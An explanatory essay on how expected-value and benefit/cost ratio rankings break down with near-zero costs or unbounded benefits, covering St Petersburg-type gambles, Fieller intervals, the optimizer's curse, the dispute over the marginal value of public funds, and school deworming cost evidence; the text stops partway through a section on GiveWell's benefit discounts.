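# Why expected-value decisions break down when benefits are unbounded or costs approach zero, and what bounds can repair

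## The rule of maximising benefit per unit of cost, and four ways it can fail

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares how much good different uses of money would do. Health services use it to decide which medicines to buy, environmental agencies to pick conservation projects, and charity evaluators to advise donors. The usual rule is to divide each option's estimated benefit by its cost, then fund the option with the highest result until it can use no more money before moving to the next. Because outcomes are uncertain, the benefit is normally an expected one, which is the average of the benefits of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

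The rule works well for most everyday choices. It gives strange answers, or none, when a cost is very close to zero or when there is no limit on how good or bad the outcomes might be. These are different problems, though they are easy to confuse.

### Prospects, expected value and utility

In decision theory, a prospect, or gamble, is an option together with its possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, a wetland project might have a 50% chance of restoring 10 hectares and a 50% chance of restoring nothing. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome's value times that outcome's probability: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 hectares. If the project costs $1 million, its benefit/cost ratio is 5 hectares per million dollars.

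Hectares and dollars are often a poor measure of how much an outcome matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* recounts an example that Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The expected payout is 10,000 ducats whoever buys it, but a rich man may sensibly buy the ticket while a pauper should not, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has plenty. Decision theorists therefore use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, and the decision-maker maximises the expectation of that number.

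The size of those numbers matters, not only their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes the same way, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. A very large utility for one outcome can therefore determine which option scores highest.

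Utility also has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every outcome never changes which prospect has the highest expected utility, but it can change which has the highest ratio of utility to cost. Outcomes worth 5 and 12, at costs of 1 and 2, have ratios of 5 and 6. Adding 10 to both outcomes changes the ratios to 15 and 11, which reverses their order. The benefit in the ratio therefore has to be how much better things go with the project than without it, so that the constant cancels.

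### Why a fixed budget calls for a ratio

Why divide by cost at all, when one could subtract it? David Pannell's *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013) answers with three hypothetical projects competing for a limited budget:

| Project | Benefit | Cost | Benefit/cost ratio | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1.1 | 1 |

Suppose the budget is 2 and the manager can fund part of a project. A manager who ranks projects by benefit per unit of cost funds all of project 1 and half of project 2, for a benefit of 8.5. One who ranks by net benefit (benefit in the units of cost, minus cost) funds only project 2, for a benefit of 7. One who ignores cost funds two-sevenths of project 3, for a benefit of about 2.3. Pannell also simulated 1,000 funding rounds, each with 100 candidate projects and enough money for a tenth of them. Ranking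 by net benefit lost 12% of the achievable benefit, and ranking by benefit alone lost 19%. These losses depend on how tight the budget is.

Funding options in order of benefit per dollar maximises the total benefit from a fixed budget, because any other plan can be improved by moving money to an option with a higher ratio. If a plan spends a dollar on something that yields 2 units of benefit per dollar, while an option that yields 5 can still use more money, moving the dollar gains 3 units. This argument doesn't apply to a funder who can always find more money. That funder should pay for everything with a positive net benefit, in any order.

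Health economists use the same rule with the ratio inverted. They calculate an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost per extra unit of health, and fund medicines in order from the lowest ratio until the money runs out. *Health Economic Assessment* traces the idea to Weinstein and Zeckhauser in 1973. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* points out that computer scientists know it as the "greedy" method for the knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most value into a bag of limited size.

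Two of the proof's conditions fail fairly often. One is that the options are divisible. If Pannell's manager has a budget of 8 and cannot part-fund projects, following the ratio order means funding projects 1 and 2 for a benefit of 12, and leaving 5 unspent because project 3 costs 7. Projects 1 and 3 together would have cost exactly 8 and yielded 13.

The other condition is constant returns, meaning that the next dollar does as much as the last. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators assume something close to this when they divide past benefits by past costs and project the result forward. In their example, a farmer needs two workers to lift a rock. The first worker can't move it alone, so a farmer who extrapolated from that worker's output would never hire the second. Côté and Steuwer accept the assumption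 for bed nets but reject it for campaigns against entrenched customs. Footbinding lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. If a campaign followed that pattern, its measured ratio of benefit to cost could stay near zero until shortly before it succeeded. A formula called the Shapley value can in principle divide the credit among everyone whose contribution was needed, but Côté and Steuwer doubt that anyone in aid work ever has the information to apply it.

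The ratio also depends on which costs are in the denominator. Pannell considers a project with benefits of $10 million that needs $2 million from the funding programme and $1 million from elsewhere. Dividing the benefits by all the costs gives 3.3. Subtracting the outside money from the benefits and dividing by the programme's share gives 4.5. Pannell prefers the second method, since the denominator should include only costs that draw on the limited budget. This follows from the dollar-moving argument, but it means the ratio can rise just because outsiders pay more of the cost. If they paid $2.9 million of the same $3 million, the ratio would be 7.1 divided by 0.1, or 71. With a denominator that small, a modest accounting error would change the ratio greatly.

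### The argument of *Keeping it Real*

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible, and much of its charity advice rests on ratios of this kind. In 2022 its main discussion site invited criticism of the movement. The entries in the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* include a short essay called *Keeping it Real*, which a user named calumdavey posted on 23 August 2022. (The username matches the name of the lead author of Davey, Aiken and colleagues' *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme* (2015), and deworming is the essay's first example.)

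According to the essay, the ratio of benefit to cost becomes an unstable guide when costs approach zero or benefits approach plus or minus infinity, and finite bounds make it usable again. The essay gives three examples, each with a remedy.

- Mass deworming in schools has small benefits, on the essay's account, but tops charity rankings because people treat its cost as virtually zero. The remedy is to count the costs they have missed, such as delivering the pills and crowding out other school programmes.
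- Artificial intelligence could have limitless benefits, because a machine more intelligent than people might design ever more capable successors. The remedy is to discount benefits to future generations, or to count only people alive now and technology available within 20 years.
- Climate change can look infinitely bad once the calculation includes trillions of possible future people. The remedy is to discount future lives heavily after some number of generations.

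The essay also describes what happens to people who reason with the unbounded versions. A single discovery about costs can move a top-ranked charity far down the rankings. People can give any amount of money to a cause with infinite potential benefit and still have reason to give more, while an infinite threat encourages apathy.

Something different goes wrong in each example, and the essay uses the word "infinite" loosely. A cost that is virtually zero is still positive, so the ratio of benefit to cost is large but finite. Trillions of people is also a finite number. Machine capability that grows without limit is unbounded, meaning it has no finite ceiling, but it is still finite on any given date.

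A gamble with unbounded prizes can still have a finite expected value, because the expectation depends on the probabilities as well as the prizes. For example, a gamble that pays n dollars with probability 1/2^n pays $1 with probability one half, $2 with probability one quarter and $3 with probability one eighth. It has no top prize, but its expected value is $2. The St Petersburg gamble keeps the same probabilities but doubles the prize at each step, paying 2^n dollars. Each possible prize then adds $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many prizes, so the expectation diverges, meaning that the sum grows without limit.

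### Four failures under one word

"Unstable" can refer to at least four different problems. The mildest is sensitivity, where a small error in one input changes the ranking. A project with a benefit of 10 and an estimated cost of 0.01 has a ratio of 1,000 and ranks above a rival at 500, but if the true cost is 0.03, the ratio is 333 and the rival ranks higher. All the numbers are finite and there is a right answer, but nobody can measure the cost precisely enough to find it. Deworming, as the essay describes it, is an example of sensitivity.

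The rule can also produce ties that better measurement does not break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) gives the example of the Petrograd game, the St Petersburg gamble with every prize raised by $1. Petrograd pays more however the coins fall, but both games have infinite expected value, so a person who goes by expected value has no reason to prefer it. Dividing by cost does not break the tie, because an infinite benefit divided by $1 or by $1 million is still infinite. Differences in probability do not break it either, since a one-in-ten chance of an infinite benefit has the same expected value as a one-in-a-million chance.

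Sometimes the rule gives a project no score at all, not even a tied one. If a project has an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, its net value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the rule cannot rank the project even against doing nothing. The standard example is the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game with alternating gains and losses, which Hájek and Nover's *Perplexing expectations* (2006) describes as more troublesome for decision theory than the original. Infinity divided by infinity is also undefined, so infinite costs cannot bring an infinite benefit back to a finite ratio, contrary to the essay's claim that only they could.

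The last way the rule can fail is domination, where every value is finite and the arithmetic is valid, but a tiny probability of a huge outcome decides everything. A one-in-a-billion chance of a benefit of 10 to the power 15 has an expected value of a million, so it beats a certain benefit of 1,000. The same applies to losses, and the essay's climate example, with its trillions of people, fits better here than under infinity. It is debatable whether domination is a failure, because someone who trusts both the probability and the size of the benefit may accept the result. They could not do so with infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

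Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. Suppose an audit finds that the project thought to cost 0.01 actually costs 2. Its ratio drops to 5 and is no longer sensitive to small errors in the cost, since a further error of 0.02 barely changes it. The same audit doesn't help with a project whose benefit is infinite, because the ratio is infinite whether the cost is 0.01 or 2.

Limits on utility, above and below, make every expectation finite, which removes infinite ties and undefined values. But a ceiling of 10 to the power 15 does not change the value of the one-in-a-billion gamble, and no ceiling on benefits makes a cost of 0.01 easier to measure.

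Other repairs also fix some failures and leave others. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two gambles state by state and weighting the differences by their probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this correctly ranks Petrograd above St Petersburg. But the proposal agrees with ordinary expected utility whenever there are finitely many states, so the one-in-a-billion gamble still beats the certain 1,000. Some decision theorists would instead treat very small probabilities as zero. That rules out the one-in-a-billion gamble, but it leaves a one-in-ten chance of an infinite benefit tied with a one-in-five chance of the same benefit.

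## When the cost in the denominator is close to zero

When a cost is small, a slight error in it can change the benefit/cost ratio, B/C, substantially. The derivative of the ratio with respect to cost, which measures how fast the ratio changes as the cost rises, is −B/C². For an option with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.10, the derivative is −100, so an extra cost of 0.01 lowers the ratio by about 1. For an option with a benefit of 300 and a cost of 100, the derivative is −0.03, so the same extra cost lowers the ratio by about 0.0003.

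The small option scores 10 and the large one scores 3. Suppose the evaluator overlooked 0.40 of staff time on each. The small option then costs 0.50 and scores 2, while the large one costs 100.40 and scores 2.99, so the ranking reverses. Any overlooked cost above about 0.23 on each option would reverse it.

Percentage errors in the cost matter less. Recording only half of the true cost doubles the ratio, whether that cost is 0.10 or 100. Omitting a cost distorts the ratio more for cheap options only if the omitted cost doesn't shrink along with the recorded one, as with an hour of a teacher's time. *Keeping it Real* lists delivery and crowding out as costs of school deworming, and both could be of this kind.

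### Zero and negative costs

The ratio is undefined when the cost is exactly zero, and it can put options in the wrong order when the cost is negative, meaning the project produces a saving. For example, if two projects each save 10, and the first has benefits of 10 and the second has benefits of 20, the second is better, but it scores −2 and the first scores −1. A project that costs 10 and does 10 of harm also scores −1, even though it has a net loss of 20 and the first project has a net gain of 20.

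*An Axiomatic Framework for Cost–Benefit Analysis* (Karapakula, 2022) gives more extreme cases. A policy that does 1,000 of harm and saves 0.001 has a ratio of a million, while one that does 1 of good at a cost of 0.001 has a ratio of 1,000. If a policy does 10 of harm, changing its cost from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the ratio from −1,000 to +1,000.

Karapakula's replacement divides benefit minus cost by whichever of the two is larger in absolute value. The result always lies between −2 and 2, and it no longer jumps when the cost crosses zero. But bounding the score this way doesn't correct the ranking in either of the examples above. When the cost is positive and smaller than the benefit, the new score equals 1 − C/B, which ranks options exactly as B/C does. The overlooked 0.40 therefore still reverses the ranking, by lowering the small option's score from 0.90 to 0.50 while the large option's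 stays at about 0.67. The two money-saving projects score 2 and 1.5, and the one with less benefit still gets the higher score.

### Two ways of averaging an uncertain ratio

Suppose a project has a guaranteed benefit of 1, and its cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The average cost is 1, so the ratio of the means is 1, but the mean of the ratio is infinite. Costs between 1 and 2 contribute about 0.35 to that mean. Costs between 0.5 and 1 are half as likely but give ratios twice as high, so they also contribute about 0.35. Each further halving of the cost adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. A simulation would hide this because it always returns a finite number, typically about 4 from a thousand random draws and about 8 from a million.

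The EA Forum post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* changed its advice on which average a funder should use. It begins with an intervention that costs $10,000 and has equal chances of saving 1, 100 or 199 lives. Dividing the cost by the mean of 100 lives gives $100 per life. Guesstimate, a spreadsheet program for uncertain quantities, instead gives a mean cost per life of about $3,400, because the case in which $10,000 saves one life dominates the average. The first version of the post therefore advised dividing mean cost by mean effect.

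Commenters objected that this goes wrong when the cost is what varies, and the author came to agree. In the revised post, saving a life costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990, with equal probability. A donor who pays for two lives at each price spends $6,000 on six lives, or $1,000 each. A donor who spends the whole $6,000 on one intervention, whatever its price, saves 600, 6 or about 3 lives, which averages 203 lives at about $30 each.

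The ratio of means is the right figure for a donor who has committed to a fixed amount of work and will pay whatever it costs, while mean benefit per dollar is right for one with a fixed sum who can buy as much as the price allows. *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) shows that the ratio of means follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis. That makes sense for a health service, which usually approves a medicine for all eligible patients before it knows the final bill.

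Using mean benefit per dollar also requires the price to stay the same however much is bought. In the discussion below the post, the author pointed out that a 0.001% chance of zero cost makes the mean infinite, even if the cost is otherwise a trillion dollars. One commenter accepted this, arguing that anyone who finds a free benefit should repeat it forever. Another blamed the assumption of a constant price, which holds only for small expansions.

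Arithmetic supports the second reply, because a limit on repetition makes the mean finite, although its value still depends on the limit. If the project with a cost between 0 and 2 can be repeated at most ten times, spending 1 on it has an expected benefit of 2.0. With a limit of a thousand repetitions, the expected benefit is 4.3.

Averaging benefit-cost ratios can make a harmful project look good. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of costing 1,000 and doing 10 units of harm, and a 10% chance of costing 1 and doing 20 units of good. Its average effect is −7, but its average ratio is about +2.

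### Ratios of noisy estimates

Evaluators estimate costs and benefits from samples, and statisticians often treat the errors as normally distributed, following a bell curve. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance, because the denominator can fall arbitrarily close to zero. This problem hardly matters when the denominator is many standard errors from zero. When the numerator and denominator are independent and both centre on zero, the ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. The average of a thousand Cauchy draws is spread as widely as a single draw, so averaging more draws doesn't make the estimate more precise.

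Wakker and Klaassen (1995) suggested that this difficulty explained why medical researchers had published almost no statistical analyses of cost-effectiveness ratios. Health economists divide cost by effect, so the problem arises for them when a treatment's effect is close to zero.

A method that Fieller published in 1940 can still give a confidence interval for a ratio. If r is the true ratio, the benefit minus r times the cost should average zero. That difference has a normal distribution, so a statistician can test each candidate r in the ordinary way and keep those that the test does not reject.

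Suppose the estimated benefit is 10 with a standard error of 1, and the estimated cost is 1 with a standard error of 0.2, with independent errors. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of benefit to cost runs from 6.7 to 16.9. If the standard error of the cost is 0.6 instead, the 95% confidence set includes every ratio above 4.4 and every ratio below about −57, because the true cost might be slightly above or below zero. If the standard error of the benefit also rises to 12, the set includes every real number. Franz notes that the interval is finite only when the cost differs significantly from zero.

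Any method that always gives a finite confidence interval for a ratio, as many analysts prefer, can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level, a result that Franz calls the Gleser–Hwang theorem. Reporting a ratio only when its Fieller interval is finite has the same problem.

Wakker and Klaassen offer a method that is cruder but easy to apply. It divides a high estimate of the cost by a low but positive estimate of the effect, each with 97.5% confidence, to get an upper limit on the ratio with 95% confidence. For a sepsis trial with 25 patients in each group, the limit was 224,514 per life saved, compared with 42,000 from an earlier, less formal method. If the data cannot distinguish the effect from zero, Wakker and Klaassen advise against basing the decision on the ratio.

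### Choosing the highest estimate

Ranking adds another error, even when every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all truly worth zero, with unbiased estimates that each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, because the option that ranks first tends to be one whose error was in its favour. Someone who picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85.

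The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the wrong figures to a fault in their simulation. With true values spaced 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%.

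Small costs make this worse. Imagine ten options, each with a benefit of 0.3 and a true cost of 0.10, for a true ratio of 3. The evaluator's estimate of each cost is independently and equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, which is correct on average. The estimated ratio is then 6 or 2, which averages 4, so it is too high even before the evaluator picks the highest. The highest of the ten will be 6, double the true ratio, in all but one case in 1,024. If the benefit were 300 and the cost 100, the same error of 0.05 could raise the highest ratio only from 3 to 3.0015.

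Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior expectation, the noisiest ones furthest. In the simplest version, the weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + s²), where s is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true values. The weight is 0.8 if the errors are half as spread out as the true values, and 0.2 if they are twice as spread out. But nobody observes the true values, so someone has to estimate or guess their spread.

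Another approach is to use one part of the data to choose the winner and another part to estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that cross-fitting, one such method, performs best when the options are similar. However, fresh data cannot correct a wrong model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where the benefit of a treatment rises with the dose, peaks past the halfway point and falls to zero at the full dose. Someone who fits a straight line to randomised data would choose the full dose and predict a large benefit, but the real benefit is zero.

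### Does a near-infinite ratio absorb the whole budget?

A nearly free option has a near-infinite ratio, so the rule exhausts it first, but doing so costs almost nothing and leaves nearly all the money for other options.

Suppose a funder has a budget of 100 and the two options from the start of this section. If the funder follows the mistaken ranking, they buy the small option first and spend the rest on the large one. With the overlooked costs included, the total benefit is 298.3. Spending everything on the large option would have yielded 298.8, so the mistake reduced the benefit by less than 0.2%.

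The loss is much greater if the large project is all or nothing. Even at the recorded costs, spending 0.10 on the small option leaves 99.90, which is too little to start a project that costs 100, so the funder gives up a benefit of 300 for a benefit of 1.

Wrongly assuming that a small option can be scaled up also wastes money. Suppose the option is cheap because it uses a nurse's spare hour, and each further unit costs 5 once that hour is used up. A funder who spends 100 expecting a benefit of 1,000 will get about 21. If the option can expand, but each unit costs 0.50 instead of 0.10, the same money buys a benefit of 200, when the large option would have given about 299. An overlooked cost therefore does serious damage when a lot of money is allocated by the ranking. A more careful audit would correct the unit cost but would not make a large project divisible.

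### Net benefit and its price

Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, proposed an alternative to confidence intervals for ratios. It values a unit of health at a chosen amount of money, λ. The net health benefit is the health gained minus the cost divided by λ. Multiplying by λ converts this to money, giving λ times the health gained, minus the cost. Since λ is a fixed positive number, nothing uncertain is left in the denominator.

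This removes several of the problems above. With λ set to 1, the two projects that save 10 have net benefits of 20 and 30, which ranks them correctly. The project with a cost between 0 and 2 has an average net benefit of zero instead of infinity. An overlooked cost of 0.40 lowers any net benefit by 0.40, however small the recorded cost.

Net benefit also doesn't depend on whether an item is counted as a benefit or as a negative cost. A project with a benefit of 10, an outlay of 1 and a later saving of 0.9 has a benefit-cost ratio of 10.9 if the saving is added to the numerator and 100 if it is subtracted from the denominator. Its net benefit is 9.9 either way. *Benefit‐Cost Ratios* (1992) argues that such classifications are mostly arbitrary, and that evaluation manuals should drop the ratio.

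To calculate net benefit, someone must state what a unit of benefit is worth in money. NICE, the body that recommends treatments to the British health service, uses thresholds of £20,000 and £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health. Suppose one treatment gives 1 QALY for £10,000 and an alternative gives 1.5 QALYs for £22,500. At £20,000 per QALY, their net benefits are £10,000 and £7,500. At £30,000, they are £20,000 and £22,500, so the better treatment depends on which threshold NICE uses.

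Health economists often draw a curve showing the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at each value of λ. This means the analyst doesn't have to choose a value, but the committee still has to choose one when it decides.

With a fixed budget, λ should reflect what the last dollar could buy elsewhere. In Pannell's example of three projects and a budget of 2, the last dollar bought 3.5 units of benefit, so a unit was worth about $0.29. At that value, the projects have net benefits of 0.43, 0 and −4.7. The manager should fund the first, part-fund the second and reject the third, which is the same choice the ratio gives. Net benefit did worse in Pannell's comparison because each unit was valued at a full dollar.

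### When nobody knows the probabilities

Ratios and net benefit can lead to different decisions even when the threshold is the same. In *Economic Evaluation Under Ambiguity and Structural Uncertainties*, Andrews (2025) studies a committee that sees several estimates without agreed probabilities for them, which economists call ambiguity. He uses the inverted ratio common in health economics, cost divided by benefit.

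Suppose a treatment costs £20,000 and gains either 0.5 or 1.5 QALYs, and the committee values a QALY at £25,000. If it gives the two cases equal weight, the average net benefit is £5,000, so it approves the treatment. The cost per QALY is £40,000 in the first case and £13,333 in the second. These ratios average £26,667, which is above the £25,000 threshold, so a committee that averages ratios rejects the same treatment.

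A committee might instead minimise its greatest possible regret, the gap between what it gets and the best it could have got. If it measures regret in money, wrongly approving the treatment loses £7,500 and wrongly rejecting it loses £17,500, so the committee approves. If it measures regret by distance from the threshold ratio, the figures are £15,000 for wrongly approving and £11,667 for wrongly rejecting, so it rejects. Only a committee that looks solely at the worst case makes the same decision on both measures, and it rejects the treatment.

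Andrews proves that uncertainty about the benefit causes these disagreements, because the benefit is in the denominator, and that uncertainty about the cost or the threshold does not. Charity rankings divide benefit by cost, so uncertain costs cause the disagreements there. Averaging ratios tends to make health committees too strict, but it would tend to make charity evaluators too generous. For example, if a project has a benefit of 1 and is equally likely to cost 0.1 or 1.9, its average ratio of benefit to cost is 5.3, while the ratio of the means is only 1.

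These predictions are about committees that follow stated rules, and Andrews leaves testing them on real committees to later studies. He also thinks the strictness may be useful, because manufacturers often produce the analyses themselves and there is evidence that NICE already approves too much. Switching to net benefit could make over-approval worse.

### The dispute over the marginal value of public funds

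Some government programmes have a net cost near zero because they earn back what they cost. The marginal value of public funds (MVPF) is the benefit to recipients divided by the net cost to the government, which is the programme's cost minus any later savings and extra tax revenue. *The Case for Using the MVPF in Empirical Welfare Analysis* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2022) defines the MVPF as infinite when a policy has positive benefits and no net cost.

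One of their examples is an expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, to children born after September 1983. Later savings on health care more than repaid the initial spending, so its MVPF is infinite, but its conventional benefit/cost ratio is barely above 1. They found infinite values for many programmes for low-income children, and concluded that the government had been spending too little on these children. If they are right, *Keeping it Real* is wrong to say that a truly costless option would already have been taken.

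The definition only partly fixes the sign problem. Two policies that each save 10, with benefits of 10 and 20, are no longer ranked in the wrong order, but they tie at infinity.

García and Heckman (2022), in *Three Criteria for Evaluating Social Programs*, prefer net social benefit, which is the benefit minus the full social cost. That cost includes the losses that arise when taxes change people's behaviour. They object that the MVPF ignores the scale of a programme, and that it can favour programmes with small benefits as long as revenue nearly covers the outlay. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser answer with three policies, the first two adapted from earlier work by García and Heckman. Each dollar of net government cost is assumed to cost society $1.33:

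| Policy | Benefit | Upfront cost | Recouped | Net cost | Net social benefit | MVPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 400 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Infinite |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 98.7 | 100 |

García and Heckman would choose policy 1 over policy 2. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser reply that the government could run policy 3 seventy-five times for the net cost of running policy 1 once, and get benefits of 7,500 instead of 500.

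That reply works only if policy 3 can be repeated 75 times with the same results. García and Heckman stress that benefits and costs need not grow in proportion, and Hendren and Sprung-Keyser themselves say that comparisons should involve policies of similar size. The choice also depends on which budget is limited. An agency that has 100 to spend upfront and doesn't receive the later tax revenue does best with policy 1, while a treasury that collects the revenue and can wait for it has reason to look at net cost.

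The two sides also disagree about taxes. García and Heckman say that the MVPF leaves out the social cost of raising money. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser leave it out deliberately, because they calculate a separate MVPF for each tax. By their estimates, a US reform in 1993 cost top earners $1.85 for each dollar it raised, and gave low-paid workers $1.12 for each dollar it spent. That is a loss when measured by unweighted net social benefit. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser ask whether a $1.12 gain for those workers justifies a $1.85 loss for top earners, so here too someone has to state how much a dollar to each group is worth.

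An infinite MVPF can also be much less certain than it looks. Suppose a policy has a known benefit of 100 and an estimated net cost of −1, with a standard error of 5. The estimated MVPF is infinite, but the 95% interval for the cost extends to 8.8, which would make the MVPF about 11. Karapakula used Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's data to reanalyse more than a hundred US policies and found substantial uncertainty about several MVPFs reported as infinite.

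Published studies rarely report how the errors in their estimates are correlated, so Vohra (2024), in *Inference for the Marginal Value of Public Funds*, computes the widest interval that any possible correlation would allow. For some of the eight policies he examined, information about the direction of the correlations narrowed the intervals by up to 30%. But his method approximates the ratio as a straight line near the estimate, and Franz warns that this approximation fails when the denominator is close to zero. The method is therefore least reliable for policies that almost pay for themselves, where a small error in the net cost can turn a modest MVPF into an infinite one.

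## School deworming: a test of the advice to count all the costs

Intestinal worms infect about a quarter of the people in countries where they are endemic. Children pick them up from soil contaminated with faeces, and heavy infections can stunt growth and cause anaemia. The pills that kill the worms are cheap and safe. Testing a child costs four to ten times as much as treating one, and the tests miss many infections, so health authorities often treat every pupil in a school without testing.

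If *Keeping it Real* is right about why deworming ranks highly, we would expect published cost estimates to omit things like delivery and teachers' time, and deworming to fall far down the rankings once those costs are added.

### The Kenyan school trial

Much of the case for deworming goes back to one trial in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya where more than 90% of children had worms. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) describes how a charity phased free treatment into 75 primary schools with over 32,000 pupils. Fifty schools started in 1998 or 1999 and the other 25 in 2001, which gave pupils in the first 50 an average of 2.4 more years of treatment. In 2004 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported that absenteeism had fallen by a quarter. Infections had also fallen among untreated children in the same schools and in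 other schools within 4 km, presumably because there were fewer worms to spread. Test scores did not improve, as *The Contribution of Community Health Education to Sustainable Control* points out.

Davey, Aiken and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2015 and found smaller benefits. *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children* cites an earlier review that found an average attendance gain of 1% (95% confidence interval −1% to 3%). It also criticises how the trials measured attendance and concludes that the attendance evidence does not prove that deworming is cost-effective.

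### The dispute over children's health

Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, concluded in 2015 that there was "substantial evidence" that mass treatment does not improve average nutrition or school performance (de Silva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015, *Cochrane Reviews on Deworming and the Right to a Healthy, Worm-Free Life*). It estimated that treatment increased weight by 0.08 kg, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.27 kg. An interval that wide is weak evidence that the effect is zero.

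The estimates have since moved closer together. Cochrane's 2019 update found a gain of 0.11 kg, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.24. *Meta-analysis and public policy* (Croke, Hamory and colleagues, 2024) found 0.14 kg, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. It included trials that Cochrane had left out and used more precise estimates from some of the others. Miguel and Kremer co-wrote it, so they were partly judging their own work, but the result holds when any one or two estimates are dropped.

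The benefit also depends on how many children have worms. In places where fewer than 20% have them, Croke and colleagues found a weight gain of 0.11 kg that they could not distinguish from zero. In trials that treated only children with confirmed infections, the gain was 0.65 kg.

### Earnings twenty years later

Donors who favour deworming mostly hope it will raise incomes. Hamory and colleagues followed a sample of the Busia pupils into their thirties and interviewed 84% of those still alive. People from the early-treatment schools consumed 14% more and earned 6.5% more than the others. If deworming had no effect, chance alone would produce a consumption gap at least that large about 6% of the time, and an earnings gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

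Nearly all of the gain went to people who were over 12 when the trial began. Their consumption was 46% higher. The younger group's consumption was 8% lower, but the 8% difference could be due to chance. Hamory and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the age pattern but cannot settle on one. They also warn that Busia had unusually heavy infections, which flooding during the trial probably made worse.

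*Supplementary Information for Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* counts the cost of treatment and of the extra teachers needed when healthier pupils stay in school longer. Treatment costs $0.83 per pupil per year, in dollars adjusted for local prices, and three years of it cost at most $2.27 after discounting at 10% a year. An earnings gain of $7.99 a year for 15 years, starting ten years after treatment, would cover both costs, which implies that they total about $26. The measured gain was $80 a year, worth about $257 over the same period after discounting. The benefit/cost ratio is therefore about 10, but it would be about 113 if treatment were the only cost.

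This supports the essay, since including an easily missed cost lowers the ratio more than tenfold. Some published ratios do exceed 100. In 2009, *Deworming and Development* gave one based on a cost of $0.25 per child per year, and Evidence Action's fundraising page *Giving Multiplier × Deworm the World* advertises a return of $169 per dollar.

But the drop depends on who pays the teachers. If the education ministry does, Pannell's method subtracts their cost from the benefits, and the ratio for someone funding only the treatment is still about 100. There is also no cost for extra teachers if deworming doesn't keep children in school.

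### What GiveWell counts as a cost

The essay names no ranking, but the obvious candidate is the one by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommended deworming charities for years. GiveWell's published costs cover more than the pills. Its *Deworm the World Initiative, Led by Evidence Action* (2016) gives a cost figure with and without teachers' and principals' time. GiveWell (2021) does the same for government contributions to the programme in Kenya, and GiveWell's *Unlimit Health* (2021) does so for donated drugs and government contributions at another charity.

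| Programme | Cost per child, all items | Cost without contributed items |
|---|---|---|
| Deworm the World, most programmes, 2016 | $0.79 | $0.55 |
| Deworm the World, Kenya, 2021 | $0.66 | $0.46 |
| Unlimit Health, 2021 | $1.03 | $0.40 |

GiveWell includes the contributed items in its cost estimates. Leaving them out would make the Kenyan programme look about 1.4 times as cost-effective as it is, and Unlimit Health's about 2.6 times.

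Delivery accounts for most of what the charity itself spends. Its planned 2027 budget for Kenya is $1.89 million to treat about 3.5 million children for intestinal worms, and some of them also for schistosomiasis, another parasitic disease (GiveWell, 2025). Training teachers and officials takes 39% of the money and drugs take less than 2%.

Crowding out is harder to quantify. GiveWell discussed it in a 2021 review but gave no figure. Officials in the Indian state of Rajasthan seemed to have time for more programmes, but one school principal wanted fewer because they distracted from the school day.

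### How GiveWell discounts the benefit

GiveWell's adjustments to the benefit change the ratio of benefits to costs far more than any missing cost would. In a blog post, GiveWell (2017) describes dividing the Kenyan earnings result by about ten because children elsewhere have fewer worms, and by about ten again out of caution.

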